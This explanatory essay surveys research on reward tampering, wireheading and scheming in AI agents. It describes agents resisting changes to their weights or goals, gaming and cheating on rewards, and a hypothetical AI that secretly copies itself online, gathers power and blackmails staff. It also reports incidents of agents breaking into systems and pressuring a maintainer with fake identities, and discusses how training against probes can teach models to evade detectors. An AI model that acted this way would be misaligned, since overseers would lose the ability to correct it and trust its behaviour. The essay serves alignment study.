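A reader of Byrnes's series raised a more serious problem, that the AGI would try to prevent the change. An AI that wants to win a video game will avoid an enemy that could kill its character, even if it has never met that enemy. Similarly, an AGI that wants some future result will see that new weights would make it stop pursuing that result. It might welcome changes that helped with its present goals but would resist most others. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals about the future would want to control the button, other things being equal, and he revised the essay to say so. He added that he had no good plan for using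 the feature to make AGI safe.

The table shows how the resistance would arise. The AGI judges its future by its current weights. If it expects people to press the button, it foresees finishing the report, which scores 7, instead of the month of study, which scores 10, so preventing the change is worth 3 to it. It would leave the button alone only if the thought of interfering had a valence below −3, and the designers would have to create that aversion before the AGI could reach the button. The aversion would also have to grow with the stakes, since an AGI that expected to lose 300 would need a much stronger one.

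## Agents that can deceive their own sensors

An AGI that wants to keep its present goals may stop people from changing its reward, while one that wants reward for its own sake may be tempted to change the reward itself or the information the reward depends on. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) explores this second case with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent choose what its own sensors report.

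A delusion box sits between the world and the agent, and at each step it turns the world's observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it whenever it acts. A cleaning robot could program its box to show a spotless room wherever the robot looked.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every possible world consistent with its experience.

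| What the agent seeks | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set its reward to the maximum at every step |
| A goal defined by its observations | Yes | It can show itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can show itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Not consistently | Observations that it programmed itself teach it little |

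They also worked out how sure the reward seeker must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let r̄ be its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

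An agent that usually gets 0.5 needs to be two-thirds sure. One that usually gets 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

These arguments are about idealised agents, and Ring and Orseau present most of them as informal statements instead of theorems. They point out that the reward seeker doesn't have to blind itself, because it can program the box to change only the reward and leave everything else it sees intact. If the world can also alter the agent's code, the best reward seeker may behave exactly like an agent that cares only about its own survival.

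Byrnes makes a similar argument about brain-like AGI. An AGI planning to tamper with its reward would realise that people might shut it down and repair the fault, so it would do better to first take control of the power supply or build another AI to protect it. The AGI might therefore be dangerous before it tampers with its reward, though people often imagine it as harmless, like someone in a drugged stupor.

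The knowledge seeker isn't a safe alternative. Byrnes points out that an AGI curious enough about the digits of π might wipe out humanity to make room for supercomputers that calculate more of them.

### Three ways to judge a plan

Whether an agent wants to use the box depends on how it judges its plans. The simplest design adds up the rewards it expects to receive:

V(a) = E[ Σ rₜ | a ]

Here a is a plan and rₜ is the reward at time t. The agent's reward program normally computes rₜ from the agent's latest observation, so an agent that can change the observation or the program can change rₜ.

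Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in 2011, the observation-utility maximiser, which Abram Demski discussed further in 2017. This agent predicts what would happen under each plan, then judges the result with the utility function it has now:

V(a) = Σ P(h|a) U_now(h)

U_now(h) is the value that an agent's current utility function assigns to h, a possible history of everything the agent will do and observe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that a reward-seeking agent works against every attempt to stop it from tampering, but that the problem vanishes once the agent uses its own current utility function to evaluate histories. A plan to replace the utility function then gets no credit for the high scores that the replacement would give.

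Dewey's agent can still learn what to value. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent can consider several possible utility functions and weight each by how likely it would seem after a given history.

Hibbard proposed a third design in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). Its utility depends on what the agent's world-model infers about the world:

U(h) = Σ P(s|h) u(s)

Here s is a possible history of the world itself, P(s|h) is the probability the model assigns to it given h, and u(s) is how good it would be.

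Suppose a robot has ten minutes in a dirty room and should keep the floor clean for as many of them as possible. Scrubbing takes four minutes, taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera takes one, and rewriting its reward program to give 100 a minute takes two. In this example, the observation-utility robot's utility function counts the minutes in which its camera shows a clean floor.

| Plan | Expected reward | Present utility of the images | Utility of the inferred floor |
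|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub the floor | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tape a photograph over the camera | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Rewrite the reward program | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The reward seeker rewrites its program. The observation-utility robot has no reason to, because its camera would still show dirt, but it does tape up the photograph. Only the robot that values the inferred state of the floor prefers to scrub.

A better utility function could fix the second robot. The robot's history includes its own actions, so the function could assign zero utility to images that follow the robot taping a photograph to the lens. But the designers would have to anticipate every such trick, or write a function that could detect tricks they hadn't anticipated.

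### Why beliefs can remove the motive

Hibbard's robot doesn't put a photograph in front of its camera because its world-model predicts that there would still be dirt behind the photograph, and its utility depends on the dirt. He illustrates this with an agent that has to guess the position of a switch one step ahead. The switch stays in place for four steps, then moves to a random position. A display normally shows the switch, but the agent can make the display show anything.

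If the agent watches the display, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it is right (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 87.5% of the time. If it controls the display constantly, it can't follow the switch and is right only half the time.

| | Score if guesses must match the display | Score if guesses must match the inferred switch |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the display | 0.875 | 0.875 |
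| Controls the display | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent can discover by experimenting that the switch is separate from the display. If it changes the display for a step or two and then stops, the display shows the old position again, so something other than the display must have been storing that position.

This design removes the motive to fool the sensors, but it doesn't always give the agent a reason to keep them working. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern could predict it without looking, so it would lose nothing by covering the display.

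The designers also have to identify the right part of a world-model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard does this with a description, "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to something in its model after a period of learning. He admits that a description might match nothing, which is another form of the symbol grounding problem.

### When the beliefs are wrong

A reward based on beliefs can only be as reliable as those beliefs. Suppose the robot finds a button that seems to release a fast cleaning fluid but actually freezes its camera on an old picture of a clean floor. It presses the button, and after one minute it is 90% sure the floor is clean. The robot values this plan at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 6 for scrubbing. It would prefer to scrub only if its confidence fell below two-thirds.

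This robot is mistaken, but its reward gives it no reason to stay mistaken. If it could easily check the floor, it would have a reason to do so, because finding dirt would give it a chance to clean. A robot rewarded only for clean images would have no such reason. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that agents with bad models will have simpler problems anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

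Training can also change how the world-model represents its beliefs, so that a fixed rule for computing reward from them no longer works as intended. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that applies easily to the robot. Suppose the robot's model represents 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and the rule takes the first number as the reward. After more training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 although neither the floor nor the robot's belief about it had changed, and the robot would now get more reward for believing the floor is dirty.

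An agent that foresaw this might try to stop its world-model from changing, even if the change would make the model more accurate. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent loses this motive if it plans as though its present model will stay in use. But the fixed rule must still assign the right reward to the agent's beliefs, or the agent can get reward by entering a belief state that the rule scores too highly.

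Byrnes's circuit has some protection against this. If the cortex began to represent food differently, overrides would retrain the Thought Assessors on the new representation. But this protection depends on accurate overrides, and a drug or an electrode can change those too.

### Changing the rule as well as its input

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the input to a reward function, as when the robot covers its camera, from tampering with the function itself. They analyse both with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward, though such a path doesn't prove that the motive exists.

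The main example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. At first, its reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change how much reward it gets for rocks and for diamonds.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
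| Uses its present reward function and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes in its plans | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the reward that the user intended | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

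The agent that avoids the user resembles the AGI that would stop people from changing the weights of its drives. An agent that judges plans by its present values has no motive to inflate a future reward, but it does have a motive to protect those values. Hibbard proves a version of this for an agent that rewrites itself only when it expects an improvement as measured by its present utility function. Such an agent will never replace that function, provided that nothing in its environment can rewrite its program.

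Ignoring later changes to its goal solves the problem in the grid, but the agent then plans as if its goal will stay the same, which may be wrong. Even if it expected people to change its goal next week, it might start a two-week project that nobody would finish.

The agent that learns what the user intended avoids that difficulty, but it depends on the user's answers. It therefore has a motive to make those answers more informative, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent trying to satisfy people might give them a drug that makes them easier to satisfy. Agents can end up manipulating whatever their designers treat as the true source of value.

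Everitt and colleagues recommend that an agent compute reward from its beliefs and judge plans by its present reward function, ignoring any later changes to that function. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or the inputs to it. They note that designers must still choose a good reward function and have yet to turn most of these principles into practical algorithms.

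### Where the brain fits

The brain seems to combine parts of all three designs. A sweet taste produces reward even when it comes from saccharin, as in a design that rewards observations. People can fear a spider they can't see but know is there, as in Hibbard's design. Byrnes considers his model closest to the observation-utility maximiser, because the brain's current Thought Assessors evaluate its plans.

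Hibbard's agent values an inferred state of the world, such as sugar in a drink, whereas the assessors in Byrnes's model predict the brain's own reactions, such as a sweet taste. Someone who knows that a drink contains saccharin still expects it to taste sweet, so a prediction-based reward would still favour it. Computing reward from predictions therefore removes the motive to fool the senses only where the predictors have learned to tell the real thing from an imitation.

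Everitt and colleagues give virtual reality as a real example of input tampering, since people build headsets partly to make their brains respond as if they were somewhere more interesting. People enjoy this even though they know where they really are, so at least some human rewards don't match the beliefs a person would report.

The most direct kind of tampering bypasses both senses and beliefs. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats turn on the current by pressing a lever. In later work by Olds, rats kept pressing it for as long as 24 hours without eating, drinking or resting, until they collapsed. Researchers now call such seeking of the reward signal itself "wireheading", whether in animals or machines.

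The rats had to feel the current before they wanted it. Byrnes uses cocaine to explain why. He has never tried it, but from reading about its effects he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings. Even so, he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it. His world-model contains the right information, but his Thought Assessors learn much less from reading about a feeling than from having it.

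Suppose the drug would produce a reward of 40 and the idea of taking it has a weight of 0. A plan to take it then has no appeal, even to someone who correctly predicts the reward. With the learning rule from the cake example, one dose would raise the weight to 20 and a second to 30. The person would then want the drug much more, even though their factual beliefs might hardly change.

A person who foresees addiction can refuse the first dose because their present assessors give a low score to the life of an addict, even though an addict's assessors would score another dose highly. Hibbard's agent keeps its utility function by the same reasoning. An AGI that reasoned this way might avoid experiences that would retrain it, or it might interfere with the learning process.

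### The trouble with perfect predictors

Accurate predictions, which designers usually want from a critic, are dangerous when wireheading is possible. If an AGI's assessors correctly predicted the reward from every plan, they would give an enormous score to hacking into the Steering Subsystem and setting valence to its maximum, and the AGI would then do it. In the cocaine example, the person is safe only because the predictor underestimates the reward by its full amount.

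But assessors that never learned to predict reward would be useless. Byrnes calls this a "Catch-22" in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*. He concludes that designers should judge each change to the assessors by whether it brings the AGI's wishes closer to what they intended, even when a different change would predict reward better. This aim is sensible, but it gives designers no way to block bad changes while allowing good ones.

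Byrnes expects an agent's desire for reward to fall between complete indifference and obsession. To want reward, an agent needs a concept of reward, and credit assignment has to attach value to that concept. Most people want to feel good, but they also want other things. He thinks it would be hard to avoid a weak desire for reward in an AGI.

A reader of his series suggested keeping information about the reward signal out of the AGI's world-model, so that the AGI would have no concept of the signal to value. The reader admitted this would stop working if the AGI examined its own program. The AGI could also work out that the signal exists by reading about reinforcement learning.

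### Does training make agents want reward?

Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He means that such agents can get a lot of reward but usually won't come to care mainly about it, in the sense of choosing reward without the task over the task without reward. His argument mostly concerns model-free methods that directly strengthen the behaviour and thinking that led to reward.

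In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is thinking about rubbish when the reward comes, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. Later, it learns that the button causes the reward and considers pressing it. Its training hasn't strengthened thoughts about getting reward, and pressing the button would make it care less about rubbish, so the plan is a bad one by its present values.

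One objection is that training should favour agents that seek reward, because it selects those that get a lot of it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible. Training also favours agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward just as much. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, agents that seek red objects will do as well as agents that seek reward.

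This reply shows that a desire for reward isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. As Byrnes notes, the value function "I like reward" fits any history of rewards. A desire for red objects, for example, stops fitting once a maze has a blue goal. More varied training leaves fewer alternatives that fit equally well, and Turner accepts that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward because they help with every task.

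Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward assume that the agent explores enough to discover every important reward. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so the proofs don't settle whether a real agent would learn to deceive its own sensors. If they applied to people, anyone who learned by reinforcement would eventually travel across the world to find cocaine.

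An agent might still press the button by accident early in training, and the reward would make it press again. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do. That works only if designers know where all the buttons are. His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that even an AI with no interest in reward might take control of the button to stop people from using it to change its values.

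Turner also accepts that people care about reward to some degree. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure. His argument is a good reason to doubt that reward will be the only goal of an ordinary agent trained from scratch. It is a weaker reason to expect that the agent won't tamper, because an agent can learn to tamper without caring about reward in general.

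### Trained agents that fill their own reward

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment with reinforcement learning agents whose reward came partly from satisfying internal needs, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of hunger and thirst. The agents also had a task to solve, and could relieve their needs directly. They ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, and did worse at the task than agents that weren't rewarded for satisfying needs.

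Solving the task brought the most reward at every setting the researchers checked, so these agents were not maximising their reward. That supports Turner's view that training strengthens whatever has brought reward so far. But it also means that an agent can start wireheading without any plan to maximise reward, even when the task would bring more reward.

This could happen if, for example, relieving a need gives a reward of 2 and solving the task gives 10, but a beginner succeeds at the task in only one attempt out of eight. An attempt is then worth 1.25 on average, so the agent learns to relieve its needs instead and gets too little practice at the task to improve. With a penalty of 1 each time, relief would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to keep trying the task. In the experiment, a modest penalty on relief did get the agent to return to the task. Lingering hunger may similarly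 penalize daydreaming about food.

These agents learned their habit by using the shortcut, so the result doesn't show whether a more capable AI would think of tampering before ever trying it. That possibility is harder to dismiss for language models, because their training text covers reward, wireheading and hacked scores before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen a model's reasoning about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this in his original argument, and he now considers the question empirical.

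Such experiments have to distinguish tampering from the more familiar problem of loopholes. Byrnes mentions an AI that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever, and he thinks a language model asked to fix a program's memory leaks might sometimes delete all the code. In both cases the measurement would work as designed, but its designers would have chosen the wrong thing to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the special case in which an agent interferes with the measurement itself. For example, a model that graded its own answers could raise its reward by grading generously.

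Designers can close a loophole by measuring something closer to what they want, but a better measure doesn't help if the agent controls the result. The 2025 paper concludes that preventing wireheading requires systems in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will be enough for very capable agents, which may get around most defences, so they prefer designs that give an agent no motive to try.

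## Rewarding an AI for its thoughts or only for its behaviour

Keeping an agent away from its reward signal doesn't change what the agent wants. Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that almost every reward function in use would eventually give a powerful agent a dangerous desire to break rules whenever nobody will notice.

He calls these reward functions behaviorist, after the psychologists who studied what animals do and refused to discuss what they think or feel. A behaviorist reward depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. One example is the score in a video game. Another is the usual reward for chatbots in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second model, trained on people's judgements, scores the text of each answer.

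Byrnes uses "scheming" to mean pretending to be cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control or do serious harm. An agent that always behaves well because it never finds such a chance still counts as scheming. His claim is about what the agent would want to do, not whether people could stop it.

### How punishment could teach concealment

Byrnes argues that an agent in training will sometimes break a rule, go unnoticed and get a good reward, because nobody can catch every violation, especially when rules have borderline cases. Training pushes the agent's values towards whatever predicts reward best, and "don't get caught lying" predicts it better than "don't lie". If the agent is a capable planner, it can then act on this motive when it finds opportunities unlike any it met in training.

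Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for honest work, 3 for undetected cheating, and −5 for detected cheating, and that overseers detect 90% of cheating.

| What the agent can tell in advance | Learned value of cheating | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which cheating they will notice | 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 3 = −4.2 | Work honestly |
| Whether they will notice | −5 if they will, 3 if they won't | Cheat when they won't |

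Punishment works on the first agent even though the overseers miss one case in ten. Byrnes's argument therefore depends both on imperfect overseers and on an agent that can learn which violations they miss.

His main example is an AI in a laboratory that secretly sends a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers as much money and power as it can. This would help with almost any goal. If the AI wants to win video games, the copy can buy it more computing power. If it wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy can hire ghostwriters. If it wants reward itself, the copy can blackmail the staff. So the argument doesn't depend on whether training makes agents want reward, which Turner doubts.

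Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy. The weakest step is from small violations that go unnoticed in training to a plan to seize power. Byrnes describes a gradual progression from flattery to manipulation, and from leaving out a minor problem to covering one's tracks. After a commenter objected, he put less weight on this progression and granted that AI assistants might keep an agent from going far along it.

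### Whether honesty could win anyway

Byrnes recommends checking an AI with honeypots, which are traps that look like chances to misbehave unobserved. But he doubts that punishing the AI for the violations people catch, in honeypots or elsewhere, would change what it wants and teach it to dislike breaking rules in general. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot later left the prison unguarded and the front door open, the man would still leave, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him want freedom any less.

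The comparison to a prisoner is weaker than it looks, because he wanted freedom before anyone punished him. An AI early in training may have no settled desire to break rules, and punishment could influence which desires it forms.

Some evidence suggests that punishment generalises. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models learned to cheat on programming tasks, and penalties for detected cheating also reduced cheating on other programming tests. For one 7-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty cut the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one test and from 14% to 3% on another. This doesn't show how the model would behave if it could tell that nobody was checking. Removing examples of cheating from the model's earlier training kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, which suggests that a model may not learn that cheating is rewarded if it rarely tries it.

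Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", and learning systems tend to favour simple solutions. Byrnes replies that agents learn exceptions when the exceptions affect reward. An agent playing Pac-Man can learn that touching ghosts is bad except when they turn blue. Simplicity would determine which of the two rules an agent learns only if the agent had no evidence, and here it has already been rewarded for violations that nobody noticed.

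But an agent gets that evidence only by breaking rules. One that has learned to value all cheating at −4.2 will stop cheating, so it won't discover the cases worth 3, just as someone who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to want it. The agent could still drift through borderline cases. It might say something it is 95% sure of, then something it is 90% sure of, and lose no reward either time. Byrnes's argument is strongest if this drift eventually wears away a good habit, but neither his essay nor these experiments show that it would.

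### Better overseers and shorter tasks

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that the reward function could get smarter alongside the agent. AI assistants might, for example, help people notice sneaky behaviour. Byrnes objected that the assistants would still make mistakes. A commenter answered that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes, and accused Byrnes of assuming that hostile AIs are flawless and helpful ones are not. Byrnes conceded one of the commenter's points and rewrote the passage.

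He still thinks the AI would want to escape if it were sure of succeeding. He compares it to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then says he wants to go to outer space. The child's parents can easily keep him out of a rocket, but they would have to follow him everywhere to prevent every experience that might make him want to go.

The commenter's argument is stronger as long as overseers keep up with the agent, because an agent that can't predict their mistakes belongs in the first row of the table. Byrnes's conclusion becomes more likely if the agent gets ahead of them, even briefly, and learns that some violations are safe to commit.

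Designers could also reward an AI only for what it achieves over a short period. A commenter argued that training would then favour power-seeking only if it increased reward within that period, and that Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that the approach is doomed. Byrnes answered that people's plans have no such limit, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The example shows that a planner can plan further ahead than its training has lasted, but not that short-term rewards would teach an AI to seek power over such long periods.

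### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The most obvious objection is that companies already train language models with behaviorist rewards, and the models don't try to stage coups. Byrnes replied in July 2025 that most of the models' ability came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and that RLHF if anything made them slightly less capable. A weak learning method that finds a flaw in its reward tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as repeating the word "bean", but a powerful one could produce an agent that pursues strange goals intelligently.

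Byrnes was more worried about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded for passing an automatic check, such as a program's tests. Models trained this way already lied and cheated fairly often. He thought they probably weren't scheming yet, but that much more of this training might wear away the good behaviour they had learned from human text.

More serious incidents had occurred by late 2026, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions two. Agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. In a separate cybersecurity evaluation, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting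 malicious code. Some people have suggested that training which rewarded cheating might explain such behaviour.

These incidents make it harder to argue that current models show nothing of the kind. But they aren't clear examples of scheming, because an agent that will do anything to finish its current task could act this way without having waited for an opportunity. It is also uncertain how much of the newest models' ability comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes said his argument would apply to future language models only if that share became overwhelming, and in 2025 he said it had not yet.

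### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks people mostly resist the slide from small violations to large ones because their rewards aren't behaviorist. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being called Omega that offers him a series of secret deals. He accepts the first, in which an alien he will never meet gets a speck of dust in its eye and 100,000 people never contract HIV. By the tenth day, Omega is offering a small bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for the destruction of a planet of happy aliens. He refuses, although nobody would ever find out.

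An AI with a behaviorist reward would lose nothing by accepting, but on Byrnes's account of compassion, he would find the very thought of the dying aliens unpleasant. He acknowledges elsewhere that people are less reliable than this example suggests, but it shows how a reward could apply even when nobody can catch the offender.

The AI equivalent of prediction-based reward in the brain would be a reward that takes some of the AI's internal activity as input. Suppose two AIs tell a user that a repaired brake is safe. One believes it, and the other knows about a remaining fault. A behaviourist reward, which depends only on behaviour, must be the same for both until someone finds the fault. If the reward also depended on their beliefs, it could differ immediately.

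### Curiosity and the noisy television

Byrnes's example of a non-behaviorist reward that researchers already use is curiosity. Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict what it would see next:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(sₜ₊₁) is a list of numbers describing the next scene, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the agent's forecast of that list, and η sets the size of the reward. The bars and the square mean the agent adds up the squared errors. Two agents can walk through the same door and see the same room, but only the one that hasn't been there before gets much reward. The reward therefore depends on what the agent knows as well as what it does. Pathak's agents learned to explore video games even when they got no points.

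An unpredictable television can trap such an agent. Suppose one number describes each scene, η is 1, and the room behind a door always has the value 1. The agent first forecasts 0 for the room, then halves its error on each visit. A television showing static has a value of +1 or −1 at random, so the best forecast is always 0 and its squared error is always 1.

| Visit | Reward for opening the door | Reward for watching the television |
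|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| After many visits | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent has nothing left to learn from the static, but it keeps getting reward.

Pathak and colleagues partly avoided this by training the description φ on a separate task, inferring the agent's action from the scenes before and after it. The description then tends to leave out things the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. This doesn't help if the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then change the picture. In a 2018 follow-up study, Pathak and others put such a television in a maze, and the agent took much longer to learn to reach its goal.

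A reward can depend on an agent's thoughts and still be a bad one. Byrnes says curiosity, for example, makes it harder to give an AI the right motives, and he describes an AGI that wants more digits of π.

### Training language models on internal features

Language models represent many concepts in their internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer of the network. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept such as "this claim is false" from those numbers. They have mostly used probes to monitor models, but in 2025 and 2026 several groups also used signals of this kind in training.

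Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a simple way to do this:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is how strongly the unwanted concept is present, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the cheating example, suppose s is 0.8 for cheating and 0.05 for honest work, and λ is 5. The reward for cheating that no overseer notices is now 3 − 4 = −1, and the reward for honest work is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

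Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, planted traits such as overconfidence in a small share of a model's training data, then tried to stop the model from learning them. Subtracting a concept score reduced the traits substantially, as did some methods that changed the prompt or the model's internal activity during training. Planted traits are a fairly easy test because the researchers know exactly what to look for.

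Another team at Goodfire tried to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. A larger model with web search first labelled claims as supported or false, and the team trained probes to reproduce these labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored how well it had done so, and these scores made up most of the reward.

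The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model.

| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
| Corrections in the text make the rest of the answer more careful | 35% |
| The corrections and retractions fix false claims | 13% |

The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the reduction didn't come from saying less. But the 58% reduction overstates the effect of the reward, because the untrained model got a reduction of about 31% when it used the same monitoring and put its corrections into the text. The clearest practical advantage was cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using the larger model as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

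Although this reward comes from internal features, it is still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. During training, the probes were applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text the trained model had written. Two models that wrote the same sentence would therefore get the same reward, even if only one of them represented it as true. Freezing the copy keeps the reward function stable, but it also prevents the reward from depending on the trained model's own thoughts.

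Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, came closer to rewarding thoughts, because their detector read the internal activity of the model being trained as it wrote code. They also labelled failed attempts to cheat as cheating, which matters for Byrnes's argument because a detector trained only on successful cheating could miss failed attempts. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model kept producing honest solutions. However, the model had cheated because its instructions permitted shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a penalty can suppress a desire that the model developed by itself.

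Some unwanted behaviour is hard to find in any single answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a model that became more sycophantic after training on pairs of better and worse answers, even though a language model judged that fewer than 1% of the pairs contained sycophancy. They measured sycophancy by telling the model that its answer to a factual question was wrong and counting how often it changed the answer. Removing suspicious examples from the data helped only slightly.

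They then changed the training objective to

L = R + λE[ν²]

where R measures how badly the model does on the original task, and ν measures how much its preference between two answers depends on the internal concept of sycophancy. E stands for the average over examples. The model may still recognise flattery, but training discourages it from preferring an answer for that reason. This kept sycophancy close to its earlier level while preserving most of the benefits of training, and it worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It isn't a reward in the strict sense, but it penalises the reasons for a choice instead of the choice itself.

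Other methods go further and use a model's own signals as its main source of reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one that lets models learn without any external reward, and another that uses a model's score for its own answer to guide training. But internal signals don't always track success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes features inside a robot's control system that seemed related to doing its task well. Selecting actions that scored much higher on these features did not make the robot succeed more often.

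### Learning not to think detectable thoughts

Rewarding an AI for its thoughts can have the same problem that Byrnes finds in behaviorist rewards. If punishing visible lies teaches an AI to avoid getting caught, punishing detected thoughts of lying might teach it to have thoughts that the detector misses. When a reader made this objection to his scheming essay, Byrnes partly agreed and said that his pessimistic argument also applies to at least some non-behaviorist rewards, including curiosity.

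In the cheating example, suppose the detector gives one kind of dishonest thought a score of only 0.2. Cheating then earns a reward of 3 − 1 = 2, more than the 0.75 for honest work, so training favours the thoughts that the detector misses, even if the AI doesn't know that the detector exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique." Both worry that people would lose the tool they most need to tell whether an AI is dangerous, while the AI might be no safer.

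Experiments so far suggest this is a real risk but not an inevitable one. Wong and colleagues found that simple penalties from detectors gave limited protection against cheating, while better-designed penalties gave more. Fel and colleagues report that models can come to represent a concept in ways the original detector no longer picks up, but in most of their settings a newly trained detector could still find it. These results come from fairly small models and from behaviour the researchers had already identified, so they can't show whether a new detector would work on a much more capable AI whose motives nobody had guessed.

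Byrnes agrees with the critics about today's language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that a brain-like AGI could be different because brains store and update beliefs and desires separately. Someone can expect rain without wanting it. In his model, reward changes what a person wants, while prediction errors change what the person believes. If a detector reads only beliefs, reward doesn't directly train those beliefs to evade the detector.

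A week later, he added that this was too simple. Suppose an AGI happens to think of two deceptive plans, and the detector flags only one. Reward won't create the undetected plan, but it will make the AGI more likely to choose it again. A plan that partly escapes the detector could also lead by small steps to one that escapes it completely. Separate beliefs and desires would therefore slow this process but not rule it out, and Byrnes says that the whole approach may not work.

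*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends such research on more general grounds. It argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so only experiments can show whether internal signals are worse than other stand-ins. It adds that training tends to find the easiest solution. If an AI can do nearly as well honestly, a detector may only have to make cheating harder than honest work. This argument is less encouraging for tasks where cheating earns far more reward.

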